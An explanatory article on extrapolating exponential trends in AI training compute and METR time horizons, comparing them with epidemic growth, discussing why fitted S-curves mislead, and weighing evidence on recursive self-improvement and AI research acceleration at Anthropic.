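# Extrapolating exponential trends in AI compute and capability, and when the extrapolation misleads

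## What does it mean to extrapolate an exponential trend?

Extrapolating a trend means assuming that a quantity will keep changing as it has so far, and reading its future values off the extended line. Many forecasts about artificial intelligence extrapolate quantities that have grown *exponentially*, meaning by the same factor in every equal period, such as tripling every year or doubling every seven months. Such growth can turn a small number into a very large one within a few years, so a forecaster who assumes only that the present pace will hold may still reach a startling conclusion. Forecasters often use comparisons to support their extrapolations. Julian Schrittwieser, an AI researcher, and Matt Shumer, an entrepreneur, liken the pattern to the early weeks of an epidemic. Others point to Moore's law, the doubling of transistor density on chips roughly every two years. Leopold Aschenbrenner,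 a former OpenAI researcher, counts the factors of ten in computing power still to come.

Most of these forecasts use two quantities. *Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP, short for floating-point operations) used to train a model. It is an input, and doesn't by itself measure what the model can do. The *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. It measures how hard the tasks are and not how long the model works on them, since AI agents usually finish several times faster than people when they succeed. Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, proposed the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025).

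If a quantity stands at x₀ today and doubles every T days, its value after t days is

x(t) = x₀ × 2^(t/T)

Here T is the *doubling time* in days. A year contains 365/T doublings, so the quantity grows each year by a factor of 2^(365/T). An *order of magnitude* (OOM) is a factor of ten, so ten doublings, a factor of 1,024, are slightly more than three orders of magnitude. Writers on AI switch freely between these units. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research institute Epoch AI, gives the growth of training compute for the leading language models in three equivalent forms, as 5 times a year, a doubling every 5.2 months, and 0.7 orders of magnitude a year.

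Other periods and quantities have had quite different growth rates. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues studied 123 milestone systems in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022) and found that training compute doubled about every 21 months between 1952 and 2010, close to the pace of Moore's law. Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI had earlier estimated a doubling time of 3.4 months for 2012 to 2018. Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon doubled every 207 days between 2019 and 2025.

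| Trend | Doubling time | Factor per year | OOMs per year | Time for ten doublings (a factor of 1,024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, 1952–2010 | 21.3 months | 1.5 | 0.17 | 17.8 years |
| Time horizon, 2019–2025 | 207 days | 3.4 | 0.53 | 5.7 years |
| Training compute, leading language models | 5.2 months | 5 | 0.7 | 4.3 years |
| Training compute, 2012–2018 | 3.4 months | 11.5 | 1.06 | 2.8 years |

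Small differences in the doubling time produce large differences in a long forecast. The 95% confidence interval around the 207-day estimate runs from 166 to 240 days. Over five years, a doubling time of 240 days multiplies the time horizon by about 195, while one of 166 days multiplies it by about 2,000.

On an ordinary chart, exponential growth looks nearly flat for most of the width and then rises steeply, and the steep part seems to have just begun wherever the chart ends. A *logarithmic chart* avoids this by giving every factor of ten the same height. Exponential growth then becomes a straight line whose slope is the growth rate. To extrapolate, one can extend the line with a ruler or fit it by regression, as Kwa and colleagues did when they regressed the logarithm of the time horizon on the models' release dates. But a logarithmic chart also makes large differences look small, so a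 point slightly off the line may be off by a factor of two.

### Exponentials and the curves that resemble them

In everyday speech "exponential" often just means fast. Three other relations appear in the same debates, and each supports a different kind of forecast.

A *power law* relates an input to an output:

y = a × x^b

In a power law, multiplying the input x by a fixed factor always multiplies the output y by a fixed factor, and the exponent b determines the size of that second factor. With b = 0.1, doubling the output takes 1,024 times the input. A power law gives a straight line only when both axes of the chart are logarithmic, and the formula does not include time. If the input grows exponentially with doubling time T, the output also grows exponentially, with doubling time T/b. If the input stops growing, so does the output, even though the power law still holds. Using a chart of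 performance against compute to forecast performance in a particular year therefore also requires a forecast of compute.

An *S-curve* starts out exponential, slows and levels off at a ceiling. The standard version, the logistic curve, is

x(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

where K is the ceiling, r is the early growth rate and m is the date of the *inflection point*, at which the curve stands at half its ceiling and stops accelerating. Long before m, the curve is almost identical to an exponential with a doubling time of 0.69/r.

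*Superexponential* growth has a doubling time that itself shrinks. The best-known form is hyperbolic growth:

x(t) = C / (s − t)

Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and the formula gives an infinite value at the date s. Infinite training compute is physically impossible, so any such curve for compute must break down before s. This is less clear for the time horizon, since Kwa and colleagues point out that a future artificial general intelligence could technically have an infinite one, because no task would be too long for it.

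On a logarithmic chart, an exponential trend is a straight line, a superexponential curve bends upward, and an S-curve bends downward. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, for models from early 2019 to March 2025, an exponential fitted the time horizons much better than a linear trend or a hyperbola. METR did not adopt a logistic curve, which is a type of S-curve, because it had seen no slowing and because small differences in early data can produce very different ceilings. These are sensible reasons to use an exponential, but they do not establish that the ceiling is far away.

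### From a line on a chart to a claim about the world

The usual argument goes a good deal further than the chart. It has four steps:

1. a past trend, in which some quantity grew by a roughly constant factor;
2. the claim that the trend will continue up to a certain date;
3. a conversion from the projected number to an ability, such as writing a large program unaided;
4. a conversion from that ability to an effect on the world, such as the loss of certain jobs.

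Kwa and colleagues forecast when an AI model would reach a time horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. A hand calculation can start from OpenAI's o3, which came out in April 2025 and had a horizon of about 110 minutes. A working month is 91 times as long, which is 6.5 doublings. At 207 days per doubling, a model would reach that horizon at the end of 2028. Kwa and colleagues' central estimate was somewhat later, in mid-2029, because o3 was above the fitted line and the hand calculation starts from o3.

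The first step can fail even though it concerns only the past. For training compute, analysts studying overlapping years found very different rates. Amodei and Hernandez estimated a doubling time of 3.4 months from 15 systems. Alex Lyzhov, who added seven later models in 2021, found a doubling time of more than two years for 2018 to 2020. Sevilla and colleagues attributed the disagreement to small samples and the assumption of a single trend. In their own data for 2016 to 2022, compute doubled every 10.7 months for the very largest models and every 5.9 months for the rest. They admitted that they sorted the models into these two groups by intuition and justified the division afterwards. Time horizon estimates depend on similar choices. When METR (2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models on a new set of tasks, the values shifted somewhat, although most stayed within the earlier confidence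 intervals.

The second step concerns the future, which error bars on past data do not cover. Kwa and colleagues gave an 80% interval about two years wide for the arrival of the one-month horizon. That interval reflects noise in the tasks, the runs, the choice of models and the fitting method. It leaves out later changes in the trend and differences between the test tasks and real work, the two sources to which they attributed most of their uncertainty. Training models to act as agents or automating AI research could speed up the trend, while limits on compute growth could slow it down. The forecast also depends heavily on the choice of past period. If the pace of 2024 and 2025 held instead of the longer average, the one-month horizon would arrive around 2027.

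Even if the horizon reaches 167 hours on schedule, the third step is still to work out what ability that number represents, and 50% reliability is too low for much real work. At 80% reliability the horizons were 4 to 6 times shorter, a delay of roughly 14 to 18 months at the measured rate. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) gets the 14-month figure by counting two doublings. The same paper notes that human working time does not explain every difference in difficulty. AI models struggle with some spatial puzzles that people solve quickly, and they are fast at some things that would take a person extremely long. METR's task lengths also come mostly from skilled people who were new to the task, as a freelance contractor would be. METR therefore warns that an 8-hour horizon does not mean that a model can do 8 hours of the work of a professional who knows the project.

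The third step is longer for training compute, because a forecaster has to relate operations to test scores and then test scores to abilities. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, devotes a chapter to this step "from scale to capabilities". The chapter comes after those on compute, money, data and energy, and before those on what AI may be able to do.

The fourth step extends the forecast beyond computer science. Kwa and colleagues chose one month partly because new employees begin to justify their salaries around then, and partly because Richard Ngo, a writer on AI forecasting, had argued that an AI able to outperform most knowledgeable people given a month for a task could also found companies and make scientific discoveries. They noted that they were forecasting a one-month horizon only on software tasks. Most jobs involve dealing with other people, and a computer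 cannot score success in them automatically, so even a model that passes every test may change an occupation slowly. The pace also depends on customers, employers and regulators.

Each step can fail while the others hold. Compute may grow as projected but improve ability less than expected, or the ability may arrive and few firms may use it. If a reader gave each of the four steps an 80% chance and treated them as independent, the whole argument would have a 41% chance of holding. The steps are probably not independent, so the figure only illustrates how confidence falls as steps are added. Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?*, a summary of the DeepMind-commissioned study, takes the second step as a premise, so its conclusions hold if scaling persists to 2030.

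A failed step can also mean that the forecast was too cautious. A contributor to Epoch AI's newsletter argued that extrapolation, used alone, underestimates AI because it anchors the forecaster to what models can already do, while most of the future economic gains will come from tasks they can't yet perform. This is a reasonable objection to the third and fourth steps, but it isn't a reason to expect the measured trend to continue.

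### Two opposite errors

Forecasters can get the second step wrong in two ways. They can keep extending a trend after whatever drove the growth has run out, or they can conclude that growth is about to stop just because it cannot go on forever.

The history of training compute offers an example of each within a few years. At the 3.4-month doubling time that Amodei and Hernandez found, compute would have grown more than 400-fold in two and a half years. But GPT-3, the most compute-intensive model of 2020, used only about 1.5 times as much as AlphaGo Zero, the most compute-intensive model of 2017, so anyone who had extended the earlier trend was wrong by orders of magnitude. Lyzhov concluded that growth had stalled, and he had good evidence for the period he examined. But anyone who took the stall for the end of rapid growth was also wrong. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for the leading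 language models has grown about 5-fold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6, which is slower than the earlier pace but still fast.

*The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, focuses on the second error. ("Sigmoid" is another word for an S-curve.) The essay argues that although every exponential flattens eventually, knowing this doesn't help anyone predict when. For example, in countries with falling birth rates, United Nations forecasters repeatedly expected the decline to level off, but the rates kept falling. The forecasters were right that the decline must stop eventually, but they had no good reason to expect it to stop just as they made their forecasts.

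The essay's main advice is to understand the process that produces the trend. In an epidemic, a forecaster can measure how fast the infection spreads and how many people it can still reach, and use these to estimate the ceiling. For a process that nobody understands, the essay's fallback is Lindy's law, the rule that a trend can be expected to last about as long again as it already has. In the essay's version, a trend that has lasted a years has an a/(a + s) chance of lasting another s years. If AI's present run began in 2019, it is seven years old and has a 78% chance of lasting two more. But the estimate depends on the starting date. If the time horizon began a faster trend in 2024, as Kwa and colleagues thought possible, that trend is two years old and has only a 50% chance of lasting two more.

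Forecasters of compute don't have to rely on such a blunt rule, because they know some of the causes of the growth. One cause is that Anthropic and OpenAI have been taking a growing share of the world's AI chips, which has let their compute grow faster than the world total. Epoch AI expects that the top laboratories may hold a much larger share within a few years, and their growth would then depend more closely on how fast manufacturers can produce chips. According to Epoch AI's dashboard, the computing power of the AI chips that manufacturers sell each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year, which is half the yearly growth factor for training compute.

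## Does AI progress grow the way an epidemic does?

In his September 2025 essay *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again*, Schrittwieser compared AI progress to the first weeks of Covid-19. Politicians and journalists, he wrote, treated a pandemic as a remote possibility long after anyone who extrapolated the case numbers could see it coming. He thinks commentators now make the same mistake about AI when they see a model blunder and conclude that AI will never do the job, or notice little difference between two successive models and conclude that progress has stopped. He cited two measures as evidence against them: METR's time horizon and GDPval, an OpenAI test in which experts from 44 occupations compare a model's work with a professional's. Extending these trends, he predicted that models would work alone for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026, and that at least one would match human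 experts across many industries by the end of that year.

In *Something big is happening in AI*, Shumer (2026) compares the present to February 2020, when few people were talking about Covid, about three weeks before the whole world changed. He believes that AI is now at the same early stage of something much bigger than Covid. His evidence is mostly his own work. He describes an app in plain English, leaves the computer for four hours and returns to find it finished. He expects people in law, finance, medicine and accounting to have the same experience soon, and cites AI developers who say one to five years. A longer version, *Something Big Is Happening* (2026), adds METR's doubling times and the claim that GPT-5.3 Codex, an OpenAI coding model, was "instrumental in creating itself".

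Schrittwieser mainly argues that people fail to see where steady growth leads. Shumer's longer version also points to a mechanism. If each AI model helps build the next, progress might lead to more progress, as infections lead to more infections.

### Do people misjudge exponential growth?

Psychologists call the tendency to underestimate compounding *exponential growth bias*. In the classic 1975 experiment, Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people several years of a rising pollution index and asked them to predict its value some years later. A series such as 3, 7, 20, 55, 148 grows about 2.7-fold a year and at that rate would reach about 22,000 after five more years. It was not unusual for two-thirds of the participants to answer below a tenth of the exponential value, and explaining exponential growth to them beforehand did not help. Joris Lammers, Jan Crusius and Anne Gast found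 a similar error among Americans early in the pandemic. Many thought cases were rising in a straight line, and those who learned to avoid the mistake were more willing to support social distancing.

This research partly supports Schrittwieser. But Wagenaar and Sagaria scored every answer against the exponential continuation, even though a few numbers can't guarantee that growth will continue at the same rate. A participant who guessed low may have been bad at compounding, or may have expected pollution to level off. The dispute about AI is largely over whether the growth rate will hold, and a person can doubt that without making an arithmetic error.

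In *Exponentially counterintuitive*, Kucharski recommends estimating doubling times with the "rule of 72", by which something that grows x% a week doubles in roughly 72/x weeks. He also suggests that people write down their predictions and compare them with what happens, since they easily forget how much they underestimated the growth. The comparison would also show when forecasters had expected too much growth.

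### Why a virus spreads exponentially

An epidemiologist has a reason to expect exponential growth that does not depend on the chart. Each infected person can infect others, so twice as many cases today cause about twice as many new cases tomorrow. The *SIR model*, which goes back to work by William Kermack and Anderson McKendrick in 1927, puts this into equations. It divides a population of N people into the susceptible (S), the infected (I) and the recovered (R), who cannot catch the disease again:

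dS/dt = −β × S × I/N

dI/dt = β × S × I/N − γ × I

dR/dt = γ × I

Here β is the number of people one infected person would infect each day if everyone were susceptible, and γ is the fraction of infected people who recover each day. The ratio β/γ is the *basic reproduction number*, R₀, which is the average number of people one case infects when the whole population is susceptible.

At the start S/N is close to 1, so the second equation becomes dI/dt = (β − γ) × I. The increase is proportional to the number already infected, so the growth is exponential. With an R₀ of 2.5 and an average infection lasting a week, the number of infected people grows by about 24% a day and doubles every 3.2 days.

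The same equations show where the growth ends. As people recover and become immune, each case infects only 2.5 × S/N others. When only 40% of the population is still susceptible, each case infects one other person on average, and the number of infected people peaks. By then 60% of the population has caught the virus. The epidemic continues after the peak because about 23% of the population is then infected and can still pass the virus on. In the end about 89% will have caught it.

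A forecaster who knows R₀ can calculate all these percentages in the first week, provided nobody changes their behaviour. The population also limits the number of doublings. A virus that starts with one person cannot double 33 times, because it would have to infect more people than there are on Earth.

In 2020 people stayed at home, governments closed schools and workplaces, and the first wave in most countries peaked long before 60% of the population had caught the virus. So even the model's ceiling holds only if people don't change their behaviour, and the date of the peak is much harder to calculate than its height.

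### How epidemic forecasts went wrong

Some of the best-known COVID-19 forecasts of 2020 fitted a curve to deaths instead of modeling transmission. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington assumed that daily deaths would follow a bell shape, falling about as fast as they had risen. In late March it forecast about 81,000 deaths in the United States over the following four months, with a range of roughly 38,000 to 162,000. In early April it lowered the forecast to about 60,000 deaths by early August. The death toll passed 60,000 before the end of April and 150,000 by early August. Roman Marchant and colleagues found that the next day's deaths fell outside the 95% intervals of IHME's early forecasts as much as 70% of the time. In May IHME added a model of transmission.

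The White House Council of Economic Advisers published a cruder attempt on 5 May 2020. Its chart of daily deaths included a "cubic fit", a third-degree polynomial curve that dropped to about zero in mid-May, when more than a thousand Americans were still dying each day. A cubic can fit past data quite well, but nothing about how a virus spreads makes deaths follow one.

Forecasting remains difficult even with a model of contagion. In *The turning point and end of an expanding epidemic cannot be precisely forecast* (2020), Mario Castro, Saúl Ares and colleagues added confinement to the SIR model and fitted it to data from Spain. They could not tell from a slowdown in new infections when the peak would come, or even whether the lockdown was strict enough to produce one. Their forecasts were reliable for a short time ahead, but then the possible paths spread apart extremely fast. The same problem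 appeared when they used artificial data with no errors, so better data would not have solved it. They concluded that forecasters could give only probabilities for the different outcomes.

Epidemiologists had a well-understood mechanism, a known population and daily counts, and still could not predict when the turning point would come. People who forecast that AI progress will level off have much less information, as do people who forecast that it won't for many years.

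### What would play the part of contagion in AI?

An epidemic grows without funding because existing infections cause new ones. Most of the past growth in AI's inputs came from spending. Training compute grew about 5-fold a year because companies bought more chips, largely with investors' money. If investors withdrew, compute would stop growing, no matter how many models were already in use.

AI could still feed its own growth in two ways. Better models might earn more revenue, which would pay for more chips and data, which would produce better models. Or better models might speed up the research that leads to their successors. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) model both loops in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They think the first is clearly operating within AI firms, whose revenue has typically grown about 3-fold a year. But the firms still finance most of their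 spending from outside investment, so the loop depends on investors' expectations as well as sales. Effects on the wider economy are small so far. In a survey they cite of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years.

The research loop is closer to what Shumer had in mind. It centers on *algorithmic efficiency*, which rises when developers need less compute to reach a given capability. For example, between 2019, when GPT-2 was released, and 2026, the compute needed to match it on a standard measure of training fell by a factor of about 700. Higher efficiency makes models more capable, and more capable models help researchers find further efficiencies.

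Cunningham and colleagues measure each link in this loop by an *elasticity*, the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1%. Multiplying the elasticities around the loop gives its strength:

loop strength = return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency

If the loop strength is below 1 and no outside input is growing, progress continues but its growth rate falls. At exactly 1, growth is exponential. Above 1, the growth rate itself keeps rising, so growth is faster than exponential. Cunningham and colleagues call this *self-sustaining acceleration*. A virus's reproduction number also has a threshold at 1, but above it cases grow only exponentially.

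A loop below the threshold still speeds up progress. If each case of a disease causes half a new case on average, an outbreak dies out, but each infected traveller who arrives leads to an average of 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 cases, including their own. The equations of Cunningham and colleagues give a similar result. If staff and compute keep growing steadily and the elasticities stay constant, a loop of strength L eventually multiplies the pace of capability growth by 1/(1 − L). At a strength of 0.5, capability would grow twice as fast as it would without the loop, but it would still depend on a steady supply of staff and chips from outside.

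### How strong is the loop?

Cunningham and colleagues estimated the loop's strength using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark scores into one scale. They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort had each roughly tripled every year. They put the response of capability to efficiency at about 6.5. The loop then reaches the threshold if one more point on the index raises research productivity by about 15%, since 6.5 × 0.15 is close to 1. One point is about the gap between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and its successor, Claude Opus 4.8.

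The actual gain looks smaller. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not shown that AI made software engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In 2026 Anthropic staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. If AI gave no speedup in February 2025, productivity rose fourfold over 16 points, or 9% a point, which gives a loop strength of a little under 0.6.

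That figure rests on the staff's estimate, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely too high. They also cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. With those numbers, the gain is only 2% to 4% a point, and the loop would have to be roughly three to seven times stronger to reach the threshold. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist and science-fiction writer Ramez Naam similarly estimated that the loop would need to be about 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He still expects AI to advance very fast by the standards of other technologies.

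These estimates are based on past data, and the loop may be getting stronger. Cunningham and colleagues think it is, because going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They note that OpenAI reported a 100-fold rise in six months in the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally. When Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of its human researchers, Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time, up from 50% for its 2025 models.

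A loop that crosses the threshold can also fall back below it. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes "growth spurts". For example, if two parts of training a model use equal amounts of compute and AI can improve only one of them, then even reducing that part's compute to zero would only double overall efficiency. Research may also run short of compute for experiments, of data, or of people with good judgement about what to try. The essay *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* compares such limits with the territory of an invasive species, which spreads rapidly until it has filled the land. But nobody can measure how far AI is from its limits in the way that an epidemiologist can count susceptible people.

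Even a strong loop takes time to complete. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord calls this interval the *generation time*, a term borrowed from the study of disease. For Covid it was days. For AI it can be months or years when the loop involves training a new model, and less when a model only improves the software around it.

Ord shows why the interval matters with a toy model from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose that AI does all the work of making computers faster, and the first doubling of speed takes two years. The AI runs on the faster computers, so it works twice as fast and finishes the next doubling in one year. The one after that takes half a year, and so on, so the speed would become infinite after four years. That can't happen if each cycle of improvement has some minimum length, because only a finite number of cycles would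 fit into any period, though growth may still be faster than exponential. Ord considers it highly unlikely that developers could make the cycles arbitrarily short.

### What METR found inside Anthropic

Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises Naam's arguments, one of which was that AI progress showed no sign of speeding up. Two months later, new evidence challenged that claim. METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic, including scores for models the public had not seen, and interviewed about 15 employees. It published the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that November.

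The Indian Express reports in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own version of the ECI had been rising since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. It guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

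According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if one includes models from other companies. Most of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. The result depends heavily on unreleased models too. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts METR's conclusion but concedes that, with public models alone, one could argue for a single jump at Claude Mythos with no other change in the rate.

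Outsiders can't check the explanation because Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and, according to METR, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and might show other companies how to go faster. That motive is reasonable, but the 80% figure remains METR's judgement about evidence that readers have not seen.

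According to Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, the share of the company's AI research that Claude "leads" under human supervision rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The index also measures the share of work, not the speed of progress. If the work that Claude led took no time and everything else took as long as before, research would run only 1.35 times as fast. According to Mowshowitz, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's report on its tests of the model, put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. Most of the gain may therefore come from AI that assists people. The index rose more than 26-fold in six months, but it cannot exceed 100%, which is less than four times its August level.

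The speed-up also matters for Anthropic's safety rules. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the company has set a threshold that is reached when AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In August, Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached this threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of mid-July already had, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that it looked to her, from reading the assessment and Anthropic's policy, as though AI had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

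AI progress could cross Anthropic's threshold, a doubling of its pace, without becoming self-sustaining. A loop strength of 0.5 would eventually produce about that much speedup, and it is well below the strength of 1 needed for self-sustaining progress. A loop stronger than 1 would also double the pace before raising it further. To tell the two apart, one would have to see whether the pace keeps rising while staff and compute grow steadily.

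METR's other findings give some reason to expect a further rise. It saw no significant bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Staff who used the most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double their estimate from a few months earlier. If Cunningham and colleagues had found a 12-fold gain over their 16 points, the loop would have reached the threshold. But the newest models score higher than Opus 4.8, which spreads the gain over more points, and the 12-fold figure comes from informal polls and interviews. More productive researchers also still have to share the same chips for their experiments.

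According to Noahpinion, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas studied the public data and found that AI progress had sped up but that each unit of it took more resources than the last. They concluded that new ideas in AI research were probably getting harder to find. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects models to improve at AI research as they did at mathematics, where they went from unreliable addition to solving famous problems within a few years. He thinks the two fields reward the same combination of persistence and wide knowledge.

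### The critics of the comparison

Shumer's essay drew millions of readers and many replies. Chilson and Frazier (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI, but that's the only thing Matt Shumer got right*, accept that AI can complete complex tasks at record speed, but call Shumer's tone and other conclusions irresponsible. Pavón, in *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay*, disputes Shumer's comparison of AI to Covid. He argues that Covid was biological and spread whether or not institutions were ready, while AI reaches people through markets, regulation, purchasing cycles and liability rules. He also objects that nearly all of Shumer's evidence is personal.

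Pavón's contrast is a good reason to doubt that jobs will change within weeks of a new model's release. It is a weaker objection to Schrittwieser's claim about what models will be able to do, since a model can improve before any company buys it. The contrast also overstates how freely a virus spreads. Governments and frightened citizens slowed Covid a great deal, which is one reason the early forecasts failed.

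The comparison with an epidemic does counter the common argument that AI cannot matter much soon because it does so little now. Covid case counts were also tiny at first. But the comparison can't be used to estimate AI's doubling time or its ceiling, which have to come from evidence about chips, money and research.

The comparison also depends on which outbreak one chooses. In early 2003 another coronavirus, SARS, was spreading from southern China to other countries, and a warning modelled on February 2020 would have sounded just as convincing. SARS infected about 8,000 people, and health authorities had stopped it by July. Nobody could have told the two outbreaks apart from case numbers while they were low. People with SARS were rarely infectious before they fell ill, so health workers could find and isolate them in time, whereas many people passed on Covid before they had any symptoms.

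## Can the data tell an exponential from a curve that bends?

Early measurements contain very little information about a later bend, whether the curve flattens or steepens. In 2020 epidemiologists could not predict when an epidemic would reach its turning point, even though they knew how a virus spreads. People who forecast AI often have only a series of measurements and a choice of curves to fit to them.

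### How far an S-curve falls behind

The size of the problem follows from the formula for the logistic curve. Long before its inflection point, the curve x(t) is almost the same as the exponential

E(t) = K × e^(r(t − m))

Dividing the logistic curve by this exponential gives

x(t) / E(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(t − m))) = 1 − x(t)/K

The logistic curve falls below the exponential by a percentage equal to the share of the ceiling it has reached. At 5% of the ceiling it is 5% lower, at 20% it is 20% lower, and at the midpoint it is half the exponential. If a measurement may be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, you can't tell the two curves apart from a single measurement until the midpoint, when the quantity has only one doubling left before the ceiling.

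The time a logistic curve takes to rise from a fraction a of its ceiling to a fraction b, counted in early doubling times, is

log₂ [ b/(1 − b) ÷ a/(1 − a) ]

A logistic curve takes log₂ 9, or about 3.2, of its initial doubling times to rise from 10% of its ceiling to its midpoint. If the time horizon doubled every 207 days at first, that rise would take almost 22 months.

A forecaster can also look at the growth rate instead of the level, but it falls below the exponential's by the same fraction as the level does. At 10% of the ceiling, a doubling time that started at 207 days has lengthened only to 230 days, which is still within the 166 to 240 days that Kwa and colleagues gave as the interval for their estimate.

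Taking many readings reduces random error, but it does not remove errors that all the models share because they took the same tests. The forecaster also has to estimate the original exponential from the same data, so the fitted line tilts towards the bend and makes it harder to detect. Even with perfect, evenly spaced readings from 1% to 50% of the ceiling, the best straight line on a logarithmic chart would be about 13% less steep than the true early growth. The last reading would lie only about 20% below that line, although it lies 50% below the original exponential.

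### Why fitted S-curves bend too soon

One could instead fit an S-curve directly and read off its ceiling. A logistic curve has only three parameters, so in theory three perfect measurements determine it. In 2020 Constance Crozier tested this by adding random errors to points along a known S-curve, then refitting the curve by least squares as more points became available. During the exponential phase the fitted curve was far off. It was still wrong with more than 40 points, when growth had become roughly linear, and it matched the original only once the data began to level off. Real data would be harder to fit because, unlike Crozier's, they may not follow an S-curve.

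Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, who cite Crozier's demonstration, explain why such fits fail. They write the growth of a quantity y as

dy/dt = k × H(y) × y

Here k is the early growth rate and H is a damping term that starts at 1 and falls to 0 as y approaches its ceiling L. Early data give a fairly good estimate of k but little information about the ceiling, because H is still close to 1. After the inflection point, new data help to locate the ceiling but add little information about k.

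For a logistic curve, H falls linearly from the start (H = 1 − y/L), so even early data contain a faint sign of the ceiling. Other S-curves give no early sign. Sandberg and colleagues give the example H = min(1, 2 − 2y/L), where growth is perfectly exponential up to half the ceiling and then slows. Two such curves whose ceilings differ by a factor of ten can be identical until the lower one starts to bend, and even infinitely many perfect measurements before that point could not distinguish them. Someone who fits a logistic curve to those measurements will still get an estimate of the ceiling, but it will come from the assumption that the curve is logistic.

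The same thing can happen when a population has distinct parts. In one of their simulated epidemics, a tenth of the population catches the disease readily and most of the rest is immune. In another, nobody in the larger group is immune, but its members take ten days to become infectious. Case numbers in the two epidemics match for 18 days and then diverge strongly. New technologies can behave this way too, since early adopters may differ from later ones.

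Logistic curves fitted to early data also tend to put the inflection point too early, close to the date of the forecast. This makes the estimated ceiling too low, near twice the current level, because a logistic curve is at half its ceiling at the inflection point. When Sandberg and colleagues repeatedly fitted logistic curves to a simulated outbreak, the estimated inflection point kept moving later with the date of the fit until the real one arrived. They see a similar pattern in forecasts of "peak oil". In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000. Others have predicted an imminent peak ever since, while production has kept rising. Not all of these forecasters fitted an S-curve, but they had plenty of data and were studying a resource that is certainly finite.

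They advise treating a ceiling estimated before the inflection point as a lower bound, unless there is reason to think that whatever limits growth acts early. They also recommend using information from outside the data. In one test, they estimated the ceiling from five noisy readings of a logistic curve whose true ceiling was 1, and repeated this 500 times. The estimates averaged 0.88 when they also had to estimate the growth rate, and 1.04 when they knew it. This supports their recommendation less than it appears to, because they started by assuming that the ceiling was equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2, and that assumption alone gives an average of 1. But outside information clearly helps when it limits the ceiling directly, as the size of the population does in an epidemic.

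### A plateau fitted to METR's data

Early in 2026 three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, used 15 models that METR had classed as state of the art, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. Their curve was

h = γ × σ(δ₁ × d + δ₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

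In this formula, h is a model's 50% time horizon and d is its release date. The parameter γ is the ceiling, δ₁ sets the early growth rate, and δ₂ then fixes the date of the inflection point. The best fit put that date at 6 June 2025, eight months before the preprint. METR had also tried a logistic curve and reported an inflection point far in the future.

The two teams probably disagree partly because they measured error differently. METR fitted its exponential by minimising squared differences between the logarithms of the horizons, while Ge and colleagues minimised squared differences between the horizons themselves. Suppose a curve gives twice the measured horizon for two models, one measured at 2 minutes and the other at 2 hours. On the logarithmic measure, the two errors count equally. In raw minutes, the first adds 2² = 4 to the total and the second adds 120² = 14,400, which is 3,600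 times as much. The fit in raw minutes therefore depends mostly on the newest models. The curve can be wrong by a large factor for every model released before 2024 and barely increase the total error, while a slight flattening among the last few models is enough to move the inflection point into the past.

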